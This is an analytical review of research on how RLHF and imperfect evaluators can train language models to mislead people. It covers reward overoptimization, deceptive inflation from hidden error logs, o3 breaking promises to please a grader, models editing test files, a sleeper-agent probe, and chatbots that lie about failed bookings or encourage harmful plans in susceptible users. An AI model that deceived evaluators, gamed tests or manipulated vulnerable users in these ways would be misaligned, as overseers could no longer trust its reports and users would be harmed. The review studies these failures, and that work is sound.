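The most serious objection is that evaluators usually do prefer correct answers, and that this is enough for training to work. *Rate or Fate?* derives it for GRPO. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate, σ(p) the spread of rewards within a group, and J again the gap in approval between correct and wrong answers, then p changes over time at the rate

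−η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)².

Every factor except J is positive. If J is positive, the student's accuracy rises to 100%, however many wrong answers the evaluator approves. If J is negative, accuracy falls to zero.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* provides evidence for this on real tasks. Students from three model families trained against weak test suites that still separated right programs from wrong ones on average. The paper reports no increase in wrong programs that passed the tests in any family, and a decrease in one.

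The objection holds in the three-answer example if the convincing answer earns less than the correct one. When the convincing answer's reward is 0.9 instead of 1.2, accuracy rises to 79% at β = 2, 89% at β = 5 and 93% at β = 10. But the remaining mistakes are harder to spot, as with honest improvement in the earlier table. At β = 5, 96% of them are convincing, compared with 20% of mistakes before training.

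*Rate or Fate?* treats J as a constant, but when there are several kinds of wrong answer, J depends on how often the student gives each kind. Suppose the evaluator approves 75% of correct answers, 90% of convincing wrong ones and no plainly wrong ones. These rates keep the rewards in the same proportion as in the original example. At the start, 20% of wrong answers are convincing, so the evaluator approves 18% of all wrong answers and J is 0.57. When nearly all wrong answers are convincing, it approves about 90% of them and J falls to about −0.15. Measuring J before training would therefore have given false reassurance. Under strong training pressure, correct answers need to be compared with the wrong answers that earn the most reward, not with the average wrong answer.

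*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) varied this margin experimentally. One faulty checker approved wrong answers that contained the trigger word "python". When the trigger always worked, a wrong answer could receive as much reward as a correct one, and performance collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but performance did not fully collapse. One run began to fail and recovered after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked half the time, the student models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with an accurate checker.

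If a checker never rejects correct answers, a wrong answer can tie with a correct one but can't earn more. People, however, may rate a correct answer below a wrong one because the correct answer is unwelcome or badly explained. The objection that wrong answers can only tie is therefore probably weaker for RLHF than for training with tests and answer keys.

### Which answers the student can find

Training can reward only the answers the student produces. On a hard question, the correct answer may be so rare that its higher reward hardly matters. Suppose a student gives the correct answer with probability 0.001 and a convincing wrong one with probability 0.1, and the evaluator gives them rewards of 1 and 0.9. If the student samples eight answers, the correct one appears in 0.8% of groups and the convincing wrong one in 57%. In the tilted distribution, the correct answer becomes more likely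 than the wrong one only when exp(0.1β) exceeds 100, which means β must exceed about 46. At β = 10, if every other answer gets a reward of 0, the student gives the correct answer 3% of the time and the convincing wrong one 97% of the time.

A trick can also work on many questions, while a correct answer usually has to be worked out each time. The tilted distribution treats every question separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit that earns reward on one question spreads to others. The student could reuse the "python" trigger on every question, which may explain why it did so much damage even though it scored only as well as correct answers.

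The premise is most plausible at the edge of a student's ability, where the student has few correct answers to offer but can still write something fluent. Evaluators are also likely to need the most help there. The premise is false for easy questions, because a well-pretrained student may already know the answer, and inventing a persuasive alternative would be harder than giving it. The absence of growth in the leaky test suites also suggests that, for those coding tasks, learning to write working programs was a realistic option.

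### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator who reasons well can still reward the wrong thing if some of the evidence is missing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened and gives feedback based on that belief. The paper shows that when a given course of events always produces the same observation, RLHF selects the model whose behavior looks best to the evaluator.

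In one example, an assistant installs graphics software and can hide error messages. If the log contains no message about an installation, the user can't tell whether the assistant never attempted it or hid a failure. Suppose a visible failure is worth −1 to the user, a hidden failure −3 and no attempt 0. A user who sees no message and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure will value the outcome at −0.3. This is higher than the −1 for a visible failure, so the feedback rewards hiding errors, even though a hidden failure is actually worth −3. The feedback stops favoring hidden errors only when the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above one in three.

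Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation prints no message by default, so a user who suspects that the assistant skipped the work will reward it for printing a long log, even though they would rather not read one.

Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the student looks better than the truly best student would, and the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the student less than they would the truly best one, but the student performs worse. If RLHF favors a student that is not truly optimal over one that is, the favored student must show at least one of these failures.

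The gap would close if evaluators knew exactly how the student behaves and updated their beliefs perfectly, since they would then know how often an empty log hides a failure. That is hard while the student is still changing. Modeling the evaluator's limited view can help. In four simulated tests where standard RLHF failed, a version that did this found the best action in three. But some information may be missing altogether. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so it is impossible to infer from the user's choices how much they mind the suppression.

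### Reward overoptimization

The best-known experiments on optimization pressure concern the reward model's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people, because collecting enough human labels would have been impractical. Proxy reward models learned from the gold model's choices, and the researchers then optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning and best-of-N. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

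R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the proxy's size and its training data. The peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the whole gain is gone.

Accuracy in the three-answer example follows a similar curve, peaking at a KL divergence of 0.36 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) and falling to 40% at 0.98 nats.

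Later work extended the result in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality, the formula above fitted well, and correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They proved that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

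σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt.

The logarithm appears because comparisons can identify good answers only among the answers compared, and the best of n random draws improves very slowly as n grows. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to trillions. Allowing more divergence than log(pM) brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. This scaling law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

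These studies all treat the gold model's or GPT-4's judgment as the truth. If humans were the evaluators, a convincing wrong answer could raise both the proxy score and the human rating, so the usual fall in the curve might never appear.

Developers limit KL divergence partly to contain such errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this limit can fail completely when the reward is true quality plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose errors above t have probability 1/t² in the starting student's answers. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000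 adds at least as much reward, with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. The student's average reward can therefore rise by any amount while the divergence stays as small as one likes and the answers get no better.

If the probability fell as e^(−t) instead, giving errors above 1,000 a 1% chance would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty makes quality rise without limit when quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed like this and independent of quality.

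They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring strings of text found none that would make the extreme strategy worthwhile. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are less reassuring for convincing answers, because an evaluator's false positives occur only on wrong answers and so are not independent of quality. Accuracy falls in the three-answer example even though its rewards never exceed 1.2 and so cannot be heavy-tailed.

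### Students that model their grader

The tilted distribution describes blind selection, which can occur even if the student has no representation of an evaluator. A student that could predict the evaluator's reactions could also produce convincing errors in another way, by predicting which wrong answer the evaluator would accept before ever earning a reward for that answer.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The model may well "know" this, so the goal is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what really happened. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand,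 and two very different reporters fit those answers equally well. One translates the model's knowledge into words. The other, called the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer, which differs from the first reporter's answer only when the person would be wrong.

Training may even favor the human simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases where the simulator is simpler and faster than honest translation. It also shows how the simulator could get around a proposed fix that rewards reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state. The simulator could use that state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit the video. This argument is about what could satisfy a training objective and doesn't establish what current networks learn.

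In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight as its capabilities training went on. But thinking about a grader does not necessarily lead to exploiting it, since successful reward hacking remained very rare over the same period, according to a passage of theirs quoted in a skeptical reply, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*.

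*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader change what it does. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. This is normally hard to detect, because a model that seeks approval and one that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other stated that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

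Both copies then faced a coding task that they needed a file-editing tool to finish, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it. A late checkpoint of o3, from a run without safety training, broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four checkpoints, the grader's preferences gained influence over these choices relative to users' preferences, leadership's preferences and a fictional EU law. The relative influence of those three changed much less.

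These results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the graders in the documents were automated. Breaking a promise because a grader rewards completion is also different from fooling the grader. Still, if a student with this tendency could read or infer what an evaluator misses, it would not need to discover this by chance during training.

Training on flawed rewards seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. For one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models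 had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

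## Human evaluators before and after RLHF: an experiment and its re-examination

Experiments with automatic graders can show that a student exploits its training reward, but not whether people would accept the same answers. Wen and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge a student's answers before and after RLHF, on tasks with gold labels. People approved far more of the wrong answers afterwards. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 and became the best-known evidence that RLHF can induce errors in human evaluators. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training code may explain much of the result. On one of the two tasks, the student had rarely seen enough information to answer correctly.

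### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is the automatic score used in place of that verdict during training.

A language model that raises its training reward without raising the true reward has hacked its reward, but people may still notice that its answers are bad. Wen and colleagues looked for a more harmful effect, where the reward from human evaluators rises out of proportion to any gain in the true reward. They called this U-Sophistry, for unintended sophistry, and called the intended kind I-Sophistry. They expected to find U-Sophistry because a language model that learns rhetoric to satisfy a reward model trained on human judgments may also persuade people with it.

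### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answer choices, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The student had to pick one and write an argument for it. The gold label for each question came from three to five people who had no time limit.

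The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. Problems have 34 unit tests on average, and each test runs the program on one input and checks the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests.

Both students had 7 billion parameters. For reading, the researchers first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 answers with arguments from an earlier study of debate. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B to imitate 2,148 reference solutions. They then used PPO to optimize the students against three different training rewards:

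- The task-specific reading reward came from a model that had learned to imitate people's verdicts on 8,525 answers with arguments.
- The general reading reward came from a model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two models' answers to their own prompts.
- The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

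The programming reward is a rule rather than a learned model of human judgment. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train such a model, so they ran a pilot study of how evaluators work. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate this, the researchers based the reward on the two tests that the starting model's programs passed most often.

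The rule imitated the evaluators fairly well. Its results had a correlation of 0.59 with their verdicts, compared with 0.63 between the verdicts of two evaluators. Results from the full test suite had a correlation of only 0.49 with the evaluators' verdicts, so people's approval depended more on whether a program handled easy cases than on whether it was correct.

### The evaluators

Thirty-five native English speakers, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, judged the reading answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. The researchers had originally hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task. They dropped ten from each group after a trial round, including reading evaluators who agreed with whatever the model argued and programmers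 who were careless or cheated. The final groups were therefore probably less gullible than unscreened groups would have been.

Evaluators on the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Most people need about fifteen minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators had time to search the passage but not to read all of it. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. The interface blocked copying to stop them from pasting the code into ChatGPT.

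Evaluators stated their confidence that the answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval, so they counted 50% ("unsure") as a rejection.

Reading evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programming payments also depended on confidence. A correct verdict paid $9 at full confidence and $4 at partial confidence, a wrong one paid $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" always paid $2. If p is the chance that an evaluator's verdict is right, the average payments are

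full confidence: 9p + (1 − p) = 1 + 8p

partial confidence: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p.

Full confidence pays more whenever p is above one sixth. An evaluator who is only 55% sure would therefore earn an average of $5.40 by claiming certainty, instead of $3.10. Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability.

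### More approval without more accuracy

The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task from each version of the model. On 200 of these questions, the two versions were both right or both wrong, in roughly equal numbers. On the other 50, one version was right and the other wrong. The researchers reweighted the verdicts to match how often each case occurs, then compared the two versions:

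| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed. With the general reading reward it fell by 1.8 points, while approval rose by 9.4.

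The paper's abstract gives the rise in the false positive rate as "24.1%" for reading and "18.3%" for programming. Both figures are in percentage points, and the reading figure is for the model trained with the task-specific reward. In relative terms, evaluators approved wrong answers about 60% more often after RLHF on both tasks.

For the general reading reward, we can work out from the published figures which mistakes became more common. The approval rate equals the model's accuracy plus the rate of wrong approvals minus the rate of wrong rejections, and the evaluators' error rate is the sum of those two kinds of mistake. Approval rose by 9.4 points, accuracy fell by 1.8 and the error rate rose by 7.4, so evaluators wrongly approved 9.3 more answers per 100 and wrongly rejected 1.9 fewer. One would expect this if the model's arguments had become more persuasive for both correct and incorrect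 answers.

With the task-specific reward, if accuracy stayed the same, evaluators wrongly approved about 11 more answers out of every 100 and wrongly rejected about 5 more. More persuasive arguments would explain the extra approvals but not the extra rejections. After this training, evaluators did worse than a coin toss, misjudging more than half of the answers.

Each pair of false positive rates comes from about 100 questions. Assuming each answer received one verdict, sampling error alone is about 13 points in either direction. The increases of 18 to 24 points are larger than that, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

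### Checks on the result

Several checks make it unlikely that the evaluators just happened to perform worse after RLHF. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Evaluators did not know which version had written an answer, and none of them saw the same question twice.

The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the increase was not confined to a few unusually gullible people. Paired tests of whether the average increase was zero gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, as one might expect with only ten evaluators.

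People did not put in less effort either. Evaluators on the reading task used the full three minutes for both versions. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

The most informative check replaced the training reward with the true one, which required the student to choose the correct answer or pass every unit test. Evaluators judged 160 of the original questions. Accuracy rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the training rewards.

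The reading half of this check is harder to interpret than the programming half. Reading evaluators often answered "unsure" because the arguments were weak, and answering "unsure" on a wrong answer lowers the false positive rate even if the evaluator missed the mistake. In programming, the two student models differed mainly in how many tests a program had to pass to earn a reward. Evaluators judging programs from the student model trained on all the tests became more confident and better calibrated.

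### What made the wrong answers convincing

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to see what had persuaded them. In one reading question, the correct answer was that redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals could improve publications overall. The model chose a wrong answer, that it would bring publishers more money, both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it supported this answer with general reasoning about subscriptions. After RLHF, it gave what looked like quotations, with figures such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. Even if it were genuine, a benefit to the national economy would not show that publishers earn more.

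The model had invented evidence before RLHF as well, but evaluators had often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. In one earlier answer, the model began by defending choice A and ended by defending choice B, which revealed the mistake. After RLHF, its arguments tended to be more consistent, and its errors in causal reasoning were harder to notice.

Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen these tests during training. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators found the logic harder to follow and relied more on testing. They contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

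A program that passes more of the easy tests may be closer to correct. Four of the published examples give full-suite results for the programs written before and after RLHF. The later program did better in two and worse in two. In one example, the later program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite, while the earlier program, which the evaluator had rejected, passed 58.3%. In another, the later program also passed 26.8% of the full suite, but the earlier one passed none. Some of the extra approval may therefore have gone to programs that had improved without becoming fully correct.

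### A detector that failed

Wen and colleagues used a probe from research on a "sleeper agent", a model that writes flawed code only when a hidden cue is present. The method records the model's activations on two short texts, one in which an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one in which it says it is not. The difference between these activations defines a direction, and the probe scores a new program by how far the model's activations on it lie along that direction. The probe detected deliberately flawed code, with an AUC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent, but did not detect the errors of the model trained with RLHF.

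Replacing the simple direction with a small neural network and searching over its settings did not make the probe work on the student trained with RLHF. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent has a distinct internal state for writing bad code, because its training made it switch between good and bad code on cue. A student that has only learned to write programs that pass easy tests may have no such state when it writes an incorrect program. The result rules out only this kind of probe on students like this one. A probe trained directly on correct and incorrect programs might do better.

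### What the models saw during training

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to extend the experiment to feedback from AI systems. They began by repeating the reading experiment with the general reward, using the published code but no human evaluators. As in the original, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

They then noticed that their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5% of the questions. A model that answers this way produces arguments for one letter regardless of what the passage says.

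A possible explanation is that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story contained enough information to answer the question. It answered no for 88.6% of cases in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set. Its answers seem reasonably reliable, since it answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly when given the full stories.

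This greatly limits what the student could learn. If it answered perfectly on the 12% of questions for which the shortened story was sufficient and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be about 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5, or 56%. It could have exceeded that only by picking up clues from the wording of the questions and answers. The original student scored about 52% before RLHF and 50% after. Its invented quotations are also less surprising given that it had to argue about a story it had mostly not seen.

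The reward models had even less information, because the code didn't include any of the story when they scored the student's answers. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the stories. Such a model can learn what a good argument usually sounds like, but it can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. The human evaluators in the final study did have the passage, so they had more information than the reward model used in their place during training.

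Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices, which is slightly too strong. An appendix table lists the inputs for each stage of training, and the passage is not among them for either the student or the reward models. But the main text does not draw attention to this, and nothing in the table indicates that the student saw the opening of each story.

The programming task had similar but milder problems. The code limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which cut some of them off. Chandna and colleagues put the share at about 35% in their summary and roughly 30% where they describe the check. The student's programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. This is another possible explanation for the missing helper functions, unrelated to the evaluators. Still, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted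 for most of the programming result.

In their check, the starting programming model solved about 35% of the problems, so an evaluator who rejected all its programs without looking would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The actual evaluators were wrong 31.3% of the time before RLHF and 45.7% afterwards.

### Training with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward and gave both the student and the reward model the full story. Llama-2-7B can't process more than 4,096 tokens at once, so they replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B, which can handle 128,000. They also changed the prompts so that the student wrote its reasoning before its answer. The original prompts had asked for the answer first.

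This time training reward and accuracy rose together, with accuracy ending above 70%. The starting accuracy is less clear because the post gives two pairs of figures. The training curve runs from 36% to 70%, while a note compares 49% before PPO with 72% after. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so a start of 36% suggests that many responses failed for some other reason. Some probably ran out of space before giving an answer, a problem that Chandna and colleagues saw early in training. Part of the gain may have come from learning the required format. The final accuracy is still far above anything the original student achieved.

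To find out how much the full stories mattered, they ran another test with the new model and prompts, but again gave the student shortened stories and the reward model no story.

| | Original setup | New model and prompts, shortened stories | New model and prompts, full stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training | about 50% | close to chance | above 70% |
| Did accuracy fall as the reward rose? | yes, slightly | no | no, it rose |

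The full stories made accuracy rise by a large amount, along with the reward. They did not remove the earlier slight fall in accuracy, which had already disappeared with the shortened stories. Either the new model or the new prompts removed it, and Chandna and colleagues did not test these separately. Because the fall disappeared without the full stories, the result conflicts with the post's summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing stories.

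The new prompts alone might have made the hacking less rewarding, because invented quotations were among the most effective tricks in the original experiment. The prompts tell the student that a fact checker will compare its quotations with the story and that it will lose points for any that don't match. They also tell the reward model not to trust unverified quotations.

Whether the rerun produced reward hacking also depends on the definition. Chandna and colleagues define it as a rising training reward with falling accuracy. With shortened stories, their student's reward rose while its accuracy stayed near chance. This doesn't meet their definition, but a student whose arguments earn more reward without being right more often is close to what Wen and colleagues were worried about. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only about two points. The rerun had no human evaluators, so we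 don't know whether people would have found the new student's wrong answers more convincing.

The rerun covered one of the three training rewards. Each run took about three days on eight A100 processors, and the researchers cite their limited computing budget as one reason for not doing more. They see no reason why the task-specific reading reward would avoid the same problems, since its reward model never had access to the stories.

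### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues answered these criticisms in a response included in the December 2025 version of the re-examination. They describe their experiment as a model organism, meaning a model built to study a problem under controlled conditions. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, but deceiving people was not. They never prompted the student to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, the reward models differ enough from human evaluators that misleading the humans still counts as unintended.

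On realism, they argue that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this even if the leading labs can. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and earlier debate experiments had also used judges who could not read the whole story. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

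The distinction between intending a flawed reward and intending deception is reasonable, but it fits poorly with how Wen and colleagues present their contribution. They say that they study a standard RLHF pipeline, and they contrast their work with that of Denison and colleagues (2024), who designed rewards to be hacked. Wen and colleagues could reply that Denison and colleagues' rewards led the model towards misbehavior the researchers already had in mind, while their own rewards did not, but that is a narrower difference than the one between natural and artificial training.

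The comparison with hurried readers is also imperfect because someone with three minutes can at least search the passage for a quotation. The judges in the earlier debate study had help that the reward model lacked, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some settings, opposing arguments.

More importantly, the reply gives a reason why the evaluator might be weak, but no reason why the student should be. RLHF is risky when an evaluator can't check an answer that the student could have got right. In this experiment the student usually couldn't have got it right either, so the setup almost guaranteed the premise that convincing answers are easier to find than correct ones.

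A later version of the re-examination, presented at ICLR in 2026, omits this reply and states the conclusion more strongly. The first version called the experimental evidence "not comprehensive", while the later one calls it partial but says the bugs alone are enough to threaten the original conclusions.

### What the human data can support

In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, which Fluri helped supervise, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about what a model does need different kinds of evidence from claims about why it does it. Chandna and colleagues' criticism is of the second kind of claim, since it concerns how the models came to behave as they did. They did not repeat the human study, and its verdicts remain good evidence that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models after training than before.

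The experiment also shows that training a model with a poorly informed evaluator can produce answers that mislead people who have more information, at least when they are short of time. The models trained on the reading task had learned to satisfy a reward model with no access to the story, yet their arguments also worked on people who had the story in front of them.

Shortened inputs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The students trained on the true reward probably received the same shortened inputs, but evaluators' false positive rate rose much less for those students. If the inputs were the same, the flawed reward must have contributed to the larger rise. We can't tell from this comparison how large the flawed reward's effect would have been if the student had been able to find the correct answer.

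The reading results are most relevant to cases where a model lacks the information it needs but has to answer anyway, as happens when a user asks about a document that the system has silently cut short. The student had no way to say that it didn't know, so the experiment did not test whether RLHF would have rewarded it for admitting this. In ordinary RLHF, the student can usually see the material it has to discuss, so these results provide little basis for estimating how often people would be misled.

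The programming results hold up better, since most problem descriptions were complete and the student could learn to solve more of them. Their weakness is that the reward consisted of two easy tests. Developers who have a full test suite would not normally train on only two tests, and the experiments with leaky test suites found no increase in wrong programs that passed. The result is more informative about settings where people check programs with a few simple inputs.

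The re-examination does not show that ordinary RLHF is safe either. Its improved student still answered more than a quarter of the questions wrongly, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. Chandna and colleagues consider the risk plausible and say it has already appeared in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They distinguish user feedback from the paid annotators' feedback that standard RLHF relies on. Carroll had earlier studied the problem with user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on feedback from simulated users.

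## What user feedback and advice studies show

Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators whether an answer was correct, gave them the means to check it and paid them more for judging correctly. Paid annotators usually have similar instructions on what to look for, but chatbot users have none. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down when they feel like it, and the developer learns only whether they liked the answer. They may have liked it because it was correct, because it was kind or because it took their side in an argument.

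To test whether such reactions make a model misleading, researchers would have to train it on them, then measure how people react to the new answers and how good those answers are. Few studies do all of this. More often, researchers instruct a model to flatter or mislead people, which shows how easily people can be influenced but not whether training on approval would produce the same behavior.

### What a model can learn about its evaluator

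User feedback is attractive because it is free and continuous, and because satisfied users are good for business. Williams and colleagues also give reasons to distrust it. People like having their views confirmed. They rate an answer right away, although bad advice may take months to do harm. They often can't see everything the system did, and a few may reward bad behavior on purpose.

Much of this applies to annotators too. The main difference, according to Williams and colleagues, is that a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators on average. A user's messages reveal opinions, moods and worries, and a chatbot with memory can also draw on earlier conversations. Annotators who chat with the model themselves are closer to users, since their messages also reveal something about them.

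Suppose 2% of users want encouragement for a harmful plan. They approve of 90% of encouraging answers and 20% of honest ones, while everyone else approves of 10% of encouraging answers and 70% of honest ones. A model that can't tell the two groups apart gets 69% approval by being honest and about 12% by being encouraging, so training should make it honest with everyone. If users' messages reveal which group they belong to, the model can get 70.4% by encouraging the 2% and being honest with the rest, and the developer sees only a 1.4-point rise in approval.

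In the tilted distribution, encouragement's lead of 0.7 on a susceptible user's prompt multiplies its odds by exp(0.7β), whether susceptible users make up 2% of all users or half of them. In practice, a network with shared parameters might never learn such a fine distinction between users.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. The original version of the same model also played the users and rated the answers, except in one setting, where GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings. The researchers trained the student with repeated rounds of KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and therefore suits thumbs-up data better than methods that need pairs. They used four settings:

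- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for such things as drug use or violence, and the student learned to encourage them.
- In a booking task, the booking tool failed but users couldn't see the error. The student learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk users out of the trip.
- In a third setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards, and the student learned to leave out the drawbacks.
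- In political discussions, the student learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

The starting model did almost none of this, apart from some bad advice in the third setting and some sycophancy about politics. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded sound advice and as few as 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior. The background text described these few as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged harmful behavior in these users and gave the others appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the groups differed in other ways, so the result did not depend on words like "gullible".

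Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. This would be expected if nothing in the tests marks a user as susceptible.

Two remedies worked less well than the researchers had hoped. Adding safety data, even at 75% of the training mix, reduced the harmful behavior only a little but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

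When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although it had not written such reasoning during training. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people and caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

In these experiments the student did train on ratings, but they came from simulated users that the researchers designed to reward harmful answers. The results show what a student can learn from such users but don't measure how common they are. Williams and colleagues call the third setting unrealistic. They argue that this matters less given the 2% result, because even a small minority of such users could be enough to teach the student to give harmful answers.

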